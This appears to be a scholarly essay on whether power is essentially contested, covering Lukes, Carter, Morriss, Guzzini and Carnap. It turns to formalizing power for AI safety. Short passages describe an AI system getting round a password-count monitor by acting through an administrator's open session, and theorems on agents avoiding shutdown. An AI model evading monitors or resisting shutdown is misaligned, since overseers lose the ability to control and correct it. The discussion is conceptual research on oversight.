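Macdonald's (1976) reply to Lukes, *Is 'Power' Essentially Contested?*, argues that calling the concept of power essentially contested is technically mistaken and harmful. Macdonald instead attributes the disputes to people's differing values, which would mean that researchers could agree on a description of power and argue about the values separately. Suppose two residents of Gary agree that US Steel's silence kept clean air off the council's agenda for years, but only one thinks the town's prosperity was worth the smoke. They may mean the same thing by "power" even though their values differ.

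Lukes published a short reply in 1977, and his 2005 book responds to the general point. He grants that some apparent disputes arise because the word "power" has several meanings, or because people use it for different purposes. But in other cases, he argues, reasonable people who disagree morally and politically can agree about the facts and still disagree about where power lies. The two residents of Gary would be an example if one said that US Steel had run the town and the other said that it had merely been the largest employer.

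Offering the residents a clearer vocabulary would partly test Macdonald's explanation. They could say that the company "kept the issue off the agenda" but "never took part in the decision". If both residents accept this and then disagree only about whether the smoke was worth it, the explanation fits them. If they still argue about whether keeping an issue off the agenda is a way of running a town, it fits less well. Even then, they might be arguing because each wants the word "power" to carry praise or blame, in which case the dispute would come back to their values, as Macdonald would expect.

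John Gray considered what Lukes and Connolly's view implies for social science. He observed that if the basic concepts of social theory are essentially contested, then any social theory is a form of moral and political practice. Dahl's studies of who wins votes would be as much a political act as Lukes's accusation that such studies overlook the powerless. Gray thought this line of thought had been beneficial because it had strengthened scepticism in social theory and weakened dogmatic claims.

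Lukes needed more than scepticism, since he also claimed that his own view was better than its rivals and that researchers could test hypotheses framed in its terms. The two claims are compatible if values determine which questions researchers ask and evidence determines the answers. Crenson's concern about pollution may have led him to study why cities did nothing about it, but he would have been wrong if pollution had become an issue just as often in cities where people thought industry was powerful. The evidence from 51 cities can't show whether an investigator who counts only open political conflicts has left out something important about power. Crenson's study is a counterexample to Gray's conclusion if Gray means that social theory is *only* a form of political practice, but it supports him if he means that researchers cannot avoid taking part in politics when they decide what to count.

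### What Lukes changed and what he kept

Lukes corrected the original 1974 argument in the second edition, in 2005. He added two chapters to the third edition in 2021, and an edition published in early 2026 reprints the 1974 text with his new introduction on the current debate about power.

Steven Lukes wrote that one of his mistakes had been to define power by its exercise. Power is a capacity, which people can have without ever using it. US Steel would have had power over the air in Gary, Indiana, even in a year when nobody thought about the smoke. He also warned against confusing power with the resources used to exercise it. The United States, for example, had military superiority in Vietnam and still could not get its way. In its most general form, power is the ability to bring about, undergo or resist change. Power over other people is one kind of power, and domination is one kind of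 power over other people.

He had also treated each person as having a single set of interests, and had written only about relations between two parties. A steelworker in Gary has an interest in his lungs, another in his wages and perhaps another in the future of his town, and a company can serve one while harming the others. Judging its overall effect on him requires weighing these interests against one another, which may be as hard as weighing his interests against his neighbour's.

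Lukes kept his view that power can work by shaping what people want, and that it is most effective when least visible. He also still held that power is essentially contested, but now on narrower grounds. He thought that whether to count unintended effects and failures to act was mainly a question of method, which researchers could settle by choosing a definition. But he argued that comparing people's overall power requires judging how much effects on people's interests matter, and that these judgments involve taking sides in moral and political controversies.

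Domination is also difficult to identify. Lukes describes it as the ability to constrain others' choices in a way that prevents them from living as "their own nature and judgment dictate", a phrase he takes from Spinoza. Suppose a steelworker is content with the smoke because he has never imagined a steel town without it. Someone who thinks people are free whenever nobody stops them from doing what they prefer will see no domination here. Someone who thinks freedom also depends on how people came to have their preferences may see a great deal, particularly if the company influenced what the town's newspapers and schools taught him to expect. They can disagree about this even if they agree on every other fact about the steelworker.

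The revised argument is easier to defend than the original and more closely fits the measures used in AI safety. Measures based on what an agent could bring about describe a capacity and do not require anyone to be worse off. Value judgments come in when somebody decides how much each possible outcome should add to the total, as in ranking Ben's hallway against Cleo's.

Lukes still held that every definition of power is normatively loaded, including those offered as purely analytical. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) test this claim on the work of Keith Dowding, who uses rational choice theory, the study of how people pursue their goals when the results depend on what others do. Dowding defines social power as the ability to deliberately change other people's incentives to bring about an outcome. On this account, people who regularly get what they want without having to act are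 not exercising power. He calls them "systematically lucky", and his examples include capitalists and property developers, though he allows that they may be powerful as well.

By that standard, much of what Crenson attributed to US Steel's power could have been luck. Lukes and Haglund object that calling such advantages luck takes them out of politics, even though political choices helped to create them. They point out that Scandinavian countries with a history of social democracy distribute income differently from other capitalist countries, which would be hard to explain if capitalists' advantages were just good fortune. They show that Dowding's definition can lead researchers to stop asking where an advantage came from, but not that it must. Dowding could agree that political choices produced the luck, keep his narrow definition of power, and study those choices under another name.

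## Replies that power can be defined neutrally or in several ways

Rosa rents a house from Mr Ortiz, who may end her tenancy at any time with two months' notice but has never done this to a tenant in twenty years of letting houses. Dev thinks that Ortiz has power over Rosa. Karl disagrees, because Ortiz has never made her do anything. If Lukes is right that every definition of power is normatively loaded, neither can say whether Ortiz has power over her without making a value judgment. Some of Lukes's opponents try to define power in words that carry no praise or blame. Others think that Dev and Karl have different concepts in mind, each useful for some purpose, or that much of their disagreement is only about the word "power".

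### Definitions without praise or blame

Everyday political language mixes description with approval, so the political scientist Felix Oppenheim proposed rebuilding it to let people with opposed moral views state the same political facts in the same words. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of work *explication*, which means replacing an everyday concept with a more exact one and judging the result by its usefulness as well as its likeness to the original. Oppenheim treated unfreedom, for instance, as a relation between people. R is unfree with respect to P to do something if P makes it impossible or punishable for R to do it.

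By that definition, the seat-belt law makes drivers unfree, with respect to the legislature, to drive unbuckled. A libertarian and a public health officer can both accept this, because it doesn't depend on whether the law is good for drivers. They can then argue openly about whether the law is justified. Dev and Karl can also agree that Ortiz could make it impossible for Rosa to stay in the house and that he hasn't done so.

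Terence Ball's *From Hobbes to Oppenheim* describes many letters in which Oppenheim gently corrected Ball for analysing power through the ordinary use of the word. Oppenheim wanted to improve on ordinary usage. *Oppenheim and the national interest* (2001) describes his life's work as conceptual analysis "in the service of ethical and metaethical understanding", so he was not trying to keep ethics out of the study of politics. People who agree on a description can see more clearly what their moral disagreement is about.

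In *Neutrality in Political Science*, Charles Taylor rejects an assumption behind such programmes, that factual findings only tell people how to reach goals they have chosen on other grounds. He argues that anyone who explains politics relies on some view of what people need and how societies can differ, and that this view supports some political positions over others. Suppose a researcher finds that Rosa puts up with damp walls because she fears losing her home. On his view, the finding is already a reason to give tenants more security, and anyone who opposes the reform needs a reason that outweighs it.

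Oppenheim could accept all of this. The finding favours the reform because nearly everyone thinks that fear of losing one's home is bad, and the researcher's words can still be purely descriptive. But Taylor's argument shows that defining every term descriptively will not free findings of political implications.

The international relations scholar Stefano Guzzini objects more directly. In *The Concept of Power: a Constructivist Analysis* (2005), he argues that nobody can find a neutral or descriptive meaning of power, because its meaning always depends on the theory in which people use it. But a concept can depend on a theory without depending on values. The meaning of "mass" depends on a theory of mechanics, yet saying that a stone has a mass of two kilograms does not evaluate the stone. Guzzini needs a further reason to think that theories of power are different, and he finds it in what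 people do when they call someone powerful.

### Three ways to keep values out

Ian Carter, a political philosopher whose doctoral thesis on measuring freedom Lukes supervised, thinks arguments about neutrality confuse several questions. He separated these questions in a 2015 article and discusses them in *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella 2021), an interview conducted by Costella.

Carter calls a definition value-free if it contains no evaluative terms, so a definition is either value-free or not. Value-neutrality comes in degrees, because a definition is neutral relative to a set of ethical positions, and a larger set makes it more neutral. He calls a concept *value-independent* if someone can justify its definition without appealing to ethics, by pointing only to its use in explanation.

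Suppose someone defines A as having power over B if A can have B arrested or physically restrained. This definition is value-free, but it implies that police officers have power over the people of their town and that employers have none over staff they can dismiss. Many people also believe that power over others needs justifying. Anyone who combines that belief with this definition will demand a justification from the state but not from employers. The definition is therefore not neutral between libertarians and socialists, though it may be neutral in other disputes, such as one between two churches that disagree only about baptism.

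A definition can also be neutral without being value-free, as in "A has power over B if A can affect B significantly". Deciding what is significant requires a judgment about what matters, but libertarians and socialists can both accept the definition because each can interpret "significantly" in their own way. Lukes starts from a core idea close to this one, so he could agree that people share a neutral concept of power and still say that they cannot apply it neutrally.

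A computer can't evaluate "significantly", so a programmer has to replace the word with something exact. Every formula for a monitoring program will therefore be value-free in Carter's sense, and a formula's lack of evaluative words isn't evidence that it is neutral.

### Caring about a subject

A definition can be free of values even if its users had moral reasons for adopting it, though people often conclude otherwise. Suppose a city tests children's blood for lead because its officials care about children. Their concern explains why the test was done, but it does not affect the result. A technician who is indifferent to children gets the same reading as one who isn't. Values do come in when somebody decides how much lead is acceptable.

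Similarly, the hospital's managers may count an AI system's passwords because they care about patients. The count is value-free, but their decision to make it is not value-independent, since they would give an ethical reason for it.

The economist Robert Sugden argued in 2003 that people's opportunities have value as such, and that any measure of them should therefore be value-neutral. He concluded that nobody can measure opportunity, because every way of measuring it depends on some evaluative perspective. Carter replies that Sugden has at most shown that no measure is value-independent. A measure of the physical extent of the actions open to people can be value-free even if the reasons for using it are ethical.

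This reply allows for a value-free measure but concedes part of Lukes's claim. If people choose a definition for ethical reasons, those with different ethics may disagree about which one to use. Oppenheim and Carter show that Lukes is wrong if he means that every definition of power contains values, but they don't show that people can choose among definitions without relying on values.

Carter also argues against scoring options by their worth. Suppose one tenant can choose among three flats, each worth 2 points to her, and another can choose between two flats worth 4 points each. Their totals are 6 and 8. On Carter's view, the second tenant has better options, but the first has more freedom (if the number of flats can stand in for the physical extent of the actions open to each). The totals alone don't distinguish how good a tenant's options are from how much freedom she has.

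Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka pointed out that if freedom is just the value of one's options, talk of how much freedom people have overall adds nothing. They therefore wanted to drop such talk, whereas Carter wants to measure freedom differently. Matthew Kramer proposed a compromise that multiplies the physical extent of the available actions by a factor for their value. Carter rejects this too, because the factor still depends on how good it is to be free to do those particular things.

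Carter's argument assumes that freedom is valuable as such, whatever people do with it. A designer who wants a robot to protect patients' options may believe the same about the patients' power, but the hospital's managers are unlikely to believe it about the AI system's power. They care about the system's access to a password because of what it could do with that access, so a measure that gave the password no more weight than another brand of printer paper would be useless to them. The case for leaving the worth of options out of a measure of power therefore depends on whose power is being measured and for what purpose.

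### Power as an ability

Morriss (1987), in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, asks why we have concepts of power and answers that we use them for several purposes, for each of which power is best thought of as a form of ability. An ability is neither a resource nor an event, as Lukes also came to think. Guzzini (2009), in *On the measure of power and the power of measure*, gives the example of an effervescent tablet, which is able to dissolve even while dry in its packet, though it needs water to do so.

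Karl's argument about Ortiz therefore fails. He treats power as an event when he says that Ortiz has never made Rosa do anything, a mistake that writers on power call the exercise fallacy. Treating the deeds of the house as Ortiz's power would be a different mistake, because the deeds would not help him evict anyone if a court had stopped all evictions. Morriss uses *ability* for what a person could do in suitable conditions and *ableness* for what they can do as things stand. Under such a court order, Ortiz would keep the ability to evict Rosa but lack the ableness.

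People's reasons for asking determine which of these they need to know. Morriss describes three contexts in which we need the word "power". In the *practical* context, we want to know what we and others can bring about so that we can decide what to do. If Rosa is wondering whether to pay for new kitchen shelves, she needs to know what Ortiz can do as things stand and what he is likely to do. His twenty years without an eviction are highly relevant to what he is likely to do.

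In the *moral* context, we want to know whom to hold responsible. If Rosa's ceiling collapses, Ortiz may escape blame by showing that he could not have repaired it, perhaps because no builder was available. His responsibility depends on what he was able to do before the collapse and whether he knew or should have known about the crack, not on the likelihood of an eviction.

In the *evaluative* context, we judge a society by the power it gives its members. Suppose that 1,000 tenants in the town have contracts like Rosa's, and that landlords evict 30 of them in a typical year. A tenant planning her finances will want to know that the average risk is 3% a year, and Rosa has reason to think hers is lower. Someone judging the town's housing law may care more that all 1,000 could lose their homes on two months' notice, since a tenant who is safe with a kind landlord may be at risk when he sells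 the house. In the chapter *Power*, Morriss and Pansardi treat being in another person's power as a separate topic. Rosa could be in Ortiz's power in this sense even if she were certain he would never use that power.

Dev may have been judging the housing law while Karl was thinking about Rosa's plans. If so, they were answering different questions, and both answers could be right.

### Whether there is only one concept

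In *On the Concept of Power* (2015), Guido Parietti argues that there is only one overarching concept of power, which is always a power *to* do something. Power over another person is the power to affect what that person does, and power that people have together is the power to do things jointly. If a supposed power over someone isn't the power to do, obtain or prevent anything, he says, it isn't power. He also thinks nobody has produced a good definition partly because people tend to construct concepts to suit some further purpose.

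Parietti also argues that most existing definitions of power are circular. Dahl's, for example, depends on what A *can* get B to do, but "can" means "has the power to", so Dahl has explained power in terms of power. Defining power as an ability would be circular too. Parietti proposes treating power as the category of possibility in politics, a condition under which people may do and think certain things, rather than as an object that researchers observe.

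A model such as Ana's hallway lists her actions and the probability that each leads to each place. In that model, "she can reach the garden" means only that some choice of actions gets her there with a probability above zero. The calculation avoids the circle because it requires no understanding of what people can do, but whoever builds the model still needs that understanding to decide which actions to list. In a model of Rosa's tenancy, for example, a programmer must decide whether eviction is one of Ortiz's available actions, given that he might be too soft-hearted to go through with it.

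Morriss can accept that power is a single concept, since he thinks it is a form of ability in every context. He and Parietti differ mainly over whether our purposes should influence how we analyse it. Agreeing that power is a form of ability still leaves open Lukes's question of how to weigh a person's abilities against one another.

Mark Haugaard goes furthest toward defining power in several ways. In *Power: a 'family resemblance' concept*, Haugaard (2010) considers Lukes's claim that power is essentially contested a step in the right direction, but criticizes Lukes for not adopting a plural view. The idea of family resemblance comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who pointed out that board games, ball games and card games need not share any one feature, but resemble one another in overlapping ways, as relatives do. Haugaard's family of power concepts includes power to, power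 over, empowerment, legitimate power and domination.

Haugaard denies that this lets people use the word however they please. He holds that they have to justify a usage as a conceptual tool, and that one usage is better than another because it is more useful, not because it is closer to the essence of power. He thinks the worst confusion comes from moving between sociology and normative political theory without noticing that the meaning has changed. A sociologist might write that landlords have power over their tenants, meaning that tenants with short contracts complain less. A political theorist who reads "power" as "domination" will think that the sociologist has condemned the landlords.

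A definition of power can be useful to one person and harmful to another. An association of landlords might find it useful to count only actual evictions as power, while a tenants' union might prefer to count every contract that allows eviction. Haugaard's standard would help them choose a definition if they shared an aim, but they don't.

Keith Dowding, whose theory of power Lukes and Haglund criticised, thinks that many definitions of power are not rivals, because each is useful in its own context. When definitions do compete, he thinks the better one belongs to the theory that explains more. The world limits which theories explain well, because a good explanation creates expectations that may prove wrong.

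Suppose one theory equates power on a town council with money and another equates it with seats. Over 100 votes, the richest faction gets its way 55 times and the largest faction 90 times. The second theory better explains who wins votes, and a councillor's moral dislike of that result is no reason to reject it. This method works only where there is an outcome to explain. If the landlords and the tenants' union disagree about whether tenants have anything to complain of when nobody evicts them, no record of evictions could show which side has the better definition.

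### Agreeing on what to count

Guzzini gives a different reason to doubt that anyone will find one correct figure for overall power, at least in world politics. Economists can compare a bakery with a shipping company because people can exchange both for money. Politics has no equivalent of money. Military strength that works against an enemy may be useless in a trade dispute with a friend, and nobody knows how many inhabitants are worth as much as control of a major currency. The value of a resource also depends on whether others accept its use as legitimate, which Guzzini thinks no objective measure can capture.

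Governments nevertheless negotiate as if they could measure power. Guzzini takes up an idea from the political scientist Daniel Frei, who declared in a lecture at Zurich in 1969 that peace would no longer be a problem if there were a consensus on the concept of power and its measurement. Frei didn't believe researchers could discover such a measure. He thought the most anyone could hope for was that governments would agree on substitutes, some kind of status symbols to treat as signs of power. Guzzini writes that diplomats have to agree on what counts as power before they can measure it.

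An agreed measure of this kind can work without being correct. Two states might agree to compare only their warships, and the agreement might prevent a war even though a historian would call the comparison crude. But they can't settle what to count by measuring more carefully, since a state with many ships and few aircraft will want to count ships. Guzzini concludes that defining power is itself part of politics.

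### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher Chalmers describes a way to find out whether people disagree about anything besides language. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel keeps to the far side of the trunk, always facing him. People who agree about every movement can still argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. The argument ends once somebody distinguishes passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel from passing in front of it, beside it and behind it.

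Chalmers's test lets the parties check whether a dispute is verbal without defining the disputed word. They stop using the word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. As a rough check, settling that sentence either way should lead reasonable parties to agree about the original question too. If they find no such sentence, the dispute was probably verbal. Many disputes are partly verbal, so only part of the disagreement may survive the test.

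Suppose that Dev and Karl stop saying "power", along with "control", "domination" and "at his mercy". They might be left with the following disagreements:

| What Dev asserts and Karl denies | Kind of disagreement | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| If Rosa reported the damp to the council, Ortiz would give her notice. | Factual | How he has treated tenants who complained |
| Rosa puts up with the damp because she is afraid of losing the house. | Factual | Asking her, and comparing her with tenants who have secure contracts |
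| The law should not let one person's home depend on another's goodwill. | Moral | Argument, with no guarantee of agreement |
| The banned word is the right one for a right to evict that nobody uses. | Verbal | A dictionary, or a decision about how to use the word |

Chalmers recommends a special version of the test for questions such as "What is power?". The parties replace the word with two new ones, one for each definition. Let power₁ be the ability to make Rosa leave the house, and power₂ be actually getting her to do things she would not otherwise do. Dev and Karl should agree that Ortiz has power₁. If they also agree that Rosa keeps quiet about the damp because of him, they can agree that he has something close to power₂, even though he has asked for nothing. If they agree that she would have kept quiet anyway, he may have only power₁. They can also agree that she would be better off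 if he had neither. Arguing about which one is *really* power would then add nothing to their understanding of the tenancy.

The moral disagreement in the third row is different. Dev and Karl could try to state it without "should", "fair" or "wrong", but they couldn't state it without any moral words. This doesn't make it verbal. Chalmers describes a Kantian and a consequentialist who agree on all the nonmoral facts about an act but disagree about whether it was right, because they have rival theories of what makes an act right. He calls a dispute like this *bedrock*, meaning that it is substantive but no one can restate it in more basic terms. He suggests that "ought", "conscious" and "exist" may express bedrock concepts, but thinks most words don't.

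"Power" doesn't look like a bedrock word. If Dev and Karl agreed on all the facts about Ortiz and on every moral judgment about the tenancy, they would seem to have nothing left to disagree about except how to use the word. The test therefore supports Macdonald's view that the endless part of such disputes comes from people's values, not from the concept of power. But this weakens Lukes's position less than it suggests, because people comparing one person's overall power with another's would still have to decide which effects on people matter more, even if the word were banned. That is a moral question, and it may well be bedrock.

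### Why the word is not idle

Chalmers accepts that some disputes about words are important. If a community decides that an act counts as "torture", people's attitudes to the act may change greatly, even though a philosopher could distinguish two senses of the word and move on. He thinks the astronomers who argued over whether Pluto is a planet were best understood as debating how people *ought* to use "planet", given its scientific and cultural roles. Such questions are substantive, but they are about language and its effects rather than the solar system.

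Dowding's view of power is similar. He thinks that some definitions explain much the same things but carry different moral associations, and that people contest the word because of its moral role. He recommends making concepts as non-normative as possible, so that moral and political disagreements come into the open. But he also points out that it is hard to keep a word descriptive. Psychologists once used "idiot", "imbecile" and "moron" for people who scored 0–25, 26–50 and 51–70 on intelligence tests, and the words became insults even though they were defined only by scores.

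Guzzini objects to neutral definitions because of a similar observation about power. Following Connolly, he argues that to say someone has power is to assign responsibility and ask for a justification. If Dev says that Ortiz has power over Rosa, he implies that somebody could change the arrangement and that Ortiz, or the legislature, should be ready to defend it. Karl would imply that there is nothing to defend if he said that Ortiz is merely fortunate to own a house in a popular town.

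Definitions that separate power from luck show how much can depend on this. Brian Barry, as Lukes and Haglund report, defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and *decisiveness* as the increase in that probability if you try. Suppose Ortiz wants the house empty by June. If Rosa has a job offer elsewhere, there might be an 80% chance she will leave by then anyway. Ortiz's luck is then 0.8, and since giving notice would make her departure certain, his decisiveness is 0.2. If she loves the house and the chance is only 10%, his luck is 0.1 and his decisiveness is 0.9. Barry measured power by how much opposition a person can overcome. By that measure, Ortiz's power is the same in both cases, because giving notice works whatever Rosa wants.

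These definitions are precise and contain no evaluative words. Suppose rents in the town now double because a large employer has moved in, and Ortiz profits without doing anything. By Barry's definition this is luck, and Dowding would call it systematic luck. Guzzini, like Lukes and Haglund, objects that this description takes the higher rents out of politics, since nobody has to justify being lucky. He notes that Dowding later brought systematic luck into the analysis of power, though without calling it power.

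Dowding attributes much of disadvantaged groups' failure to organise to their situation and resources. For example, tenants might fail to form a union because they move house often and each would gain little. Lukes and Haglund reply that powerful people may have helped to make organising harder. Their example is the United States, where employers face only mild penalties for breaking the laws that protect workers who try to form unions.

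Guzzini also describes how the word "power" can be used to excuse the powerful as well as to demand that they justify themselves. In the 1980s, the scholar Susan Strange argued that the United States still had the power to manage the world economy, contrary to what many people believed, and that its interests had changed. If she was right, its government could no longer plead weakness and had to defend its choices. By the early 2000s, some American commentators were arguing that their country had unmatched power, and that it therefore had special duties and could not always be bound by the rules that bound other states.

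In *On power and responsibility* (2006), Clarissa Hayward criticises Lukes for separating power too sharply from the constraints that social structures impose. She thinks power relations are more legitimate the more they let the people they affect help shape them. In Rosa's case, this view shifts attention from Ortiz's conduct to whether tenants have any say in the law that lets him evict them. People could ask that question even if they decided that Ortiz himself was not responsible for Rosa's insecurity.

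Neither Guzzini's argument nor Hayward's proves that a neutral description is impossible. Dev and Karl can still state what Ortiz is able to do without using the word "power". Guzzini shows that people who describe the facts neutrally may still have to decide whether to use the word, a decision with political effects. If the hospital's rules require a staff committee to review any system with "significant power", the managers must decide whether the rota program qualifies. They could replace the word with a list of abilities, but they would have to choose the list, and the nurses would have good reason to want a say in it.

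## What one correct formalization of power would have to be

If the hospital's managers replaced their list of abilities with a formula, the nurses could still ask whether it was the correct one. By "correct" they might mean that its rankings match people's judgments about particular cases, so that it never places a prisoner above the guards (*fit*). They might mean that it is the only formula that satisfies a set of conditions everyone accepts (*uniqueness*). Or they might mean that it keeps tracking power once a capable AI system starts to optimise it, searching for whatever moves the score in the desired direction (*robustness*).

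A formula can meet one standard and fail another. A count of the AI system's passwords may fit every case the managers have seen, then become useless when the system finds a way to act through an administrator's open session. A formula can also be the only one that satisfies certain conditions without fitting every case. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) derives its measure from conditions. A person's score for a goal must be 1 once the person has reached it and 0 when it is out of reach, and a few further requirements restrict the form of the score. A formula derived this way could still give a result in some case that nobody accepts.

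### Judgments about cases

Alexander Turner found a case where his own measure, POWER, seems to give the wrong answer. In a short talk in June 2020, he imagined a dozen soldiers about to shoot someone. Human brains aren't secure systems, so there is probably some strange series of twitches that would incapacitate every soldier who saw it. POWER assumes an optimal agent, which would make those twitches and then pursue its goals. If there are 100 equally likely goals and a survivor could attain 60 of them, the victim scores 0.6, though most people would call the victim helpless.

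Turner preferred to fix the measure by asking how well this particular person, with human powers of thought, could achieve many goals. Someone who can't discover the twitches then scores 0. The revised measure fits better but is less exact. When Ben Pace asked from the audience how to tell which plans a human could find, Turner had no clean answer yet.

### Explication

Carnap's method of explication, which he described most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), gives some guidance about such trades. He called the inexact concept the *explicandum* and its exact replacement the *explicatum*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, the first step is to clarify, with examples, which uses of the word to preserve. Alfred Tarski's definition of truth, for instance, was meant for "true sentence" and does not cover "true friend".

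Carnap judged an explicatum by four criteria, each a matter of degree. It should be exact, similar enough to the old concept to serve the intended uses, and fruitful, meaning useful for stating laws or making connections with established theories. Simplicity comes last and is used to choose between candidates that otherwise do equally well.

Similarity is close to what fit means here, and Carnap allowed the other criteria to override it. Biologists stopped counting whales as fish because a different classification served their research better. On this view, the soldiers show that POWER departs from ordinary use but don't refute it, and the remaining question is whether the departure is worthwhile. For a person facing a firing squad, it isn't. But the hospital's managers may want to count plans that nobody has thought of yet when they assess the AI system, since a capable system might find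 them.

Carnap noticed that scientific concepts often develop from a classification ("warm") through a comparison ("warmer than") to a number ("25 degrees"). Power has been described in all three forms: "powerful", the dominance order, and a score in bits. Carnap thought this development was typical but not inevitable, and that some psychological concepts might never have an adequate numerical version.

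It might be best to compare power without measuring it numerically. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. One way to define "wider" precisely is by inclusion, as in the dominance order. If Ana has one try at a garden door that opens half the time, she can decide at random whether to try it and so give herself any chance of reaching the garden from 0 to 0.5. If a carpenter planes the door so that it opens 80% of the time, her range becomes 0 to 0.8. The new range contains the old one, so she has more power. Other definitions of "wider" lead to other notions of power.

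Having several explicata for one word can do more good than harm. Scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis, and Carnap found two exact concepts behind the word. Evidence confirms a hypothesis *absolutely* if the hypothesis is probable given that evidence, say above 0.5, and *incrementally* if the evidence raises the hypothesis's probability. A test result that raises the probability of a rare disease from 0.01 to 0.3 confirms the diagnosis only incrementally, while one that lowers the probability of a common infection from 0.95 to 0.9 confirms it only absolutely. Carl Hempel had shown that some plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap's distinction removed the paradox, because some of the assumptions concern one concept and some the other.

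According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an explicatum in Carnap's sense cannot be "correct", any more than a choice of language can. It can only be more or less suitable for a given purpose. Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject without solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is vague. That is a good answer to Hempel's paradox, but the nurses' worry about the rota system would remain however precisely we defined "power". Brun (2016) describes explication as re-engineering concepts for theoretical purposes, which suits a theorem about power-seeking better than it suits a monitor that a hospital installs.

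### Computability and the convergence test

Carnap's tolerance may seem hasty, because at least one everyday concept, computability, appears to have a single right formalization. Informally, a function is computable if a person with unlimited time and paper could work out its value for any input by following fixed rules, without ingenuity. Multiplication is computable in this sense, because long multiplication provides such rules.

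In the 1930s several logicians proposed exact definitions of a computable function. Alonzo Church used the lambda calculus, a notation for building functions and applying them to one another. Kurt Gödel, developing a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, used systems of equations. Alan Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. These definitions look very different, but Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing proved that they define the same functions. Given unlimited memory, ordinary programming languages can compute those functions and no others.

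Nobody can strictly prove that these are the functions people had always meant by "computable", because the everyday notion was never exact. But if each logician had merely been imposing a personal preference, it would be surprising for them all to arrive at the same functions. Turing also carefully analyzed what a human clerk does when calculating, and this persuaded Gödel, who had not accepted Church's proposal.

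We can apply a similar test to power. Researchers with different starting points write down definitions, and someone checks whether the definitions rank every pair of positions in the same order. The numbers don't have to match.

The results so far are discouraging. The measures that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared often disagreed about the best state. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish three notions of power that come apart in the case of the President of the United States:

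- *Resource control power* is the ability to direct resources that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions. The President has more of it than anyone else.
- *Goal robust power* is being well placed to achieve the goal one actually has, even if things go wrong. Whether the presidency provides it depends on the President's goal.
- *Goal agnostic power* is being likely, in an observer's estimate, to get what one wants when the observer doesn't know what that is. The President has only a moderate amount, because the office gets in the way of playing professional baseball or avoiding reporters.

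Two observers can disagree about someone's goal agnostic power without disagreeing about that person's abilities, if they have different expectations about what people want.

Failing the test doesn't prove that the search for a correct definition was misguided, because "power" may cover several concepts, as "confirms" did, and each might have its own correct definition. Passing wouldn't be conclusive either, because everyone who wrote a definition might have left out the same thing.

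### The case for one right definition

In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues for seeking the right definition even when a rough one works well today, because he expects powerful AI systems to optimise so hard that crude proxies will fail. His example is a Soviet nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and nails like lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight. This illustrates Goodhart's law, which says that a proxy for something people value stops being a good proxy once they optimise it. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives other examples of proxies, such as test scores for education and step counts for health, and discusses when maximising a proxy does harm.

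He denies that every definition is a crude proxy. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio, so they make sure the radio signal has zero correlation with the internal one. If the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the radio leaks its square, the correlation is zero because the positive and negative cases cancel out. But an eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows the internal signal is 0, and one who picks up a 1 knows it isn't.

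*Mutual information*, which measures how much one signal reduces uncertainty about another, detects this leak. Here it is about 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the internal signal. If the engineers had reduced it to zero, no analysis of the radio signal could have revealed anything about the internal signal. Wentworth calls such a definition the *True Name* of a concept, a mathematical formulation that still works as intended under heavy optimisation.

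Even a True Name can fail to protect if it is applied too narrowly. Suppose a device's secret key is one random bit, its electricity use reveals a second, independent random bit, and its radio leaks a 1 exactly when the two bits differ. The radio signal and the electricity use each have zero mutual information with the key, but anyone who observes both can work out the key. The engineers had the right definition of a leak but applied it to each signal separately.

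A definition can also be robust without being exact. If a score is within 0.1 of the true value for every option, the highest-scoring option is at most 0.2 worse than the best one. The dangerous scores are accurate for familiar options and badly wrong for strange ones. Two formulas could both stay within 0.1 of the true values and still rank nearly equal options differently, so more than one formula can be robust.

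Wentworth accepts that people sometimes succeed without a True Name. Competition and reputation led factories to make good nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets. He wants the mathematics for AI because a bad method could look fine until it was too late.

### Whether power has a True Name

Wentworth's essay lists optimisation, goals, abstraction and counterfactuals among the concepts that need this treatment. Power isn't on the list, though the list is open-ended. *The Plan − 2025 Update* describes a research programme that still centres on abstraction.

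His essay does contain a test that could apply to power. A True Name should turn up in many different instances of a concept, and researchers should be able to prove that whatever satisfies it also has the other properties people expect. Instrumental convergence gives some hope that power could pass, since agents with very different goals seem to want the same things. Turner and colleagues proved theorems that connect POWER with this tendency. However, Thorstad (2024) points out in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that several such theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and do not establish that agents will pursue power. They may therefore show that researchers have a good definition of having options, but leave open whether that is the same as having power.

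In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell uses "empowerment" in a broader sense than Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's measure. He argues that much of what humans value grows out of the pursuit of empowerment, but that it can't be their only value, because organisms that valued nothing else would never mate.

Steven Byrnes is much more pessimistic in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). He currently guesses that empowerment has no True Name, or none that would help with AI alignment. He thinks the same of agency and of corrigibility, which is roughly an AI system's openness to correction by people. He argues that people intuitively regard someone as empowered when they get what they want of their own free will, and that people imagine free will as a cause that has no cause itself. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button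 does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the press back to Bob's will. But every desire has causes, such as hunger, upbringing and other people's advice. The better an AI system understood those causes, the less basis it would have for distinguishing good advice from manipulation.

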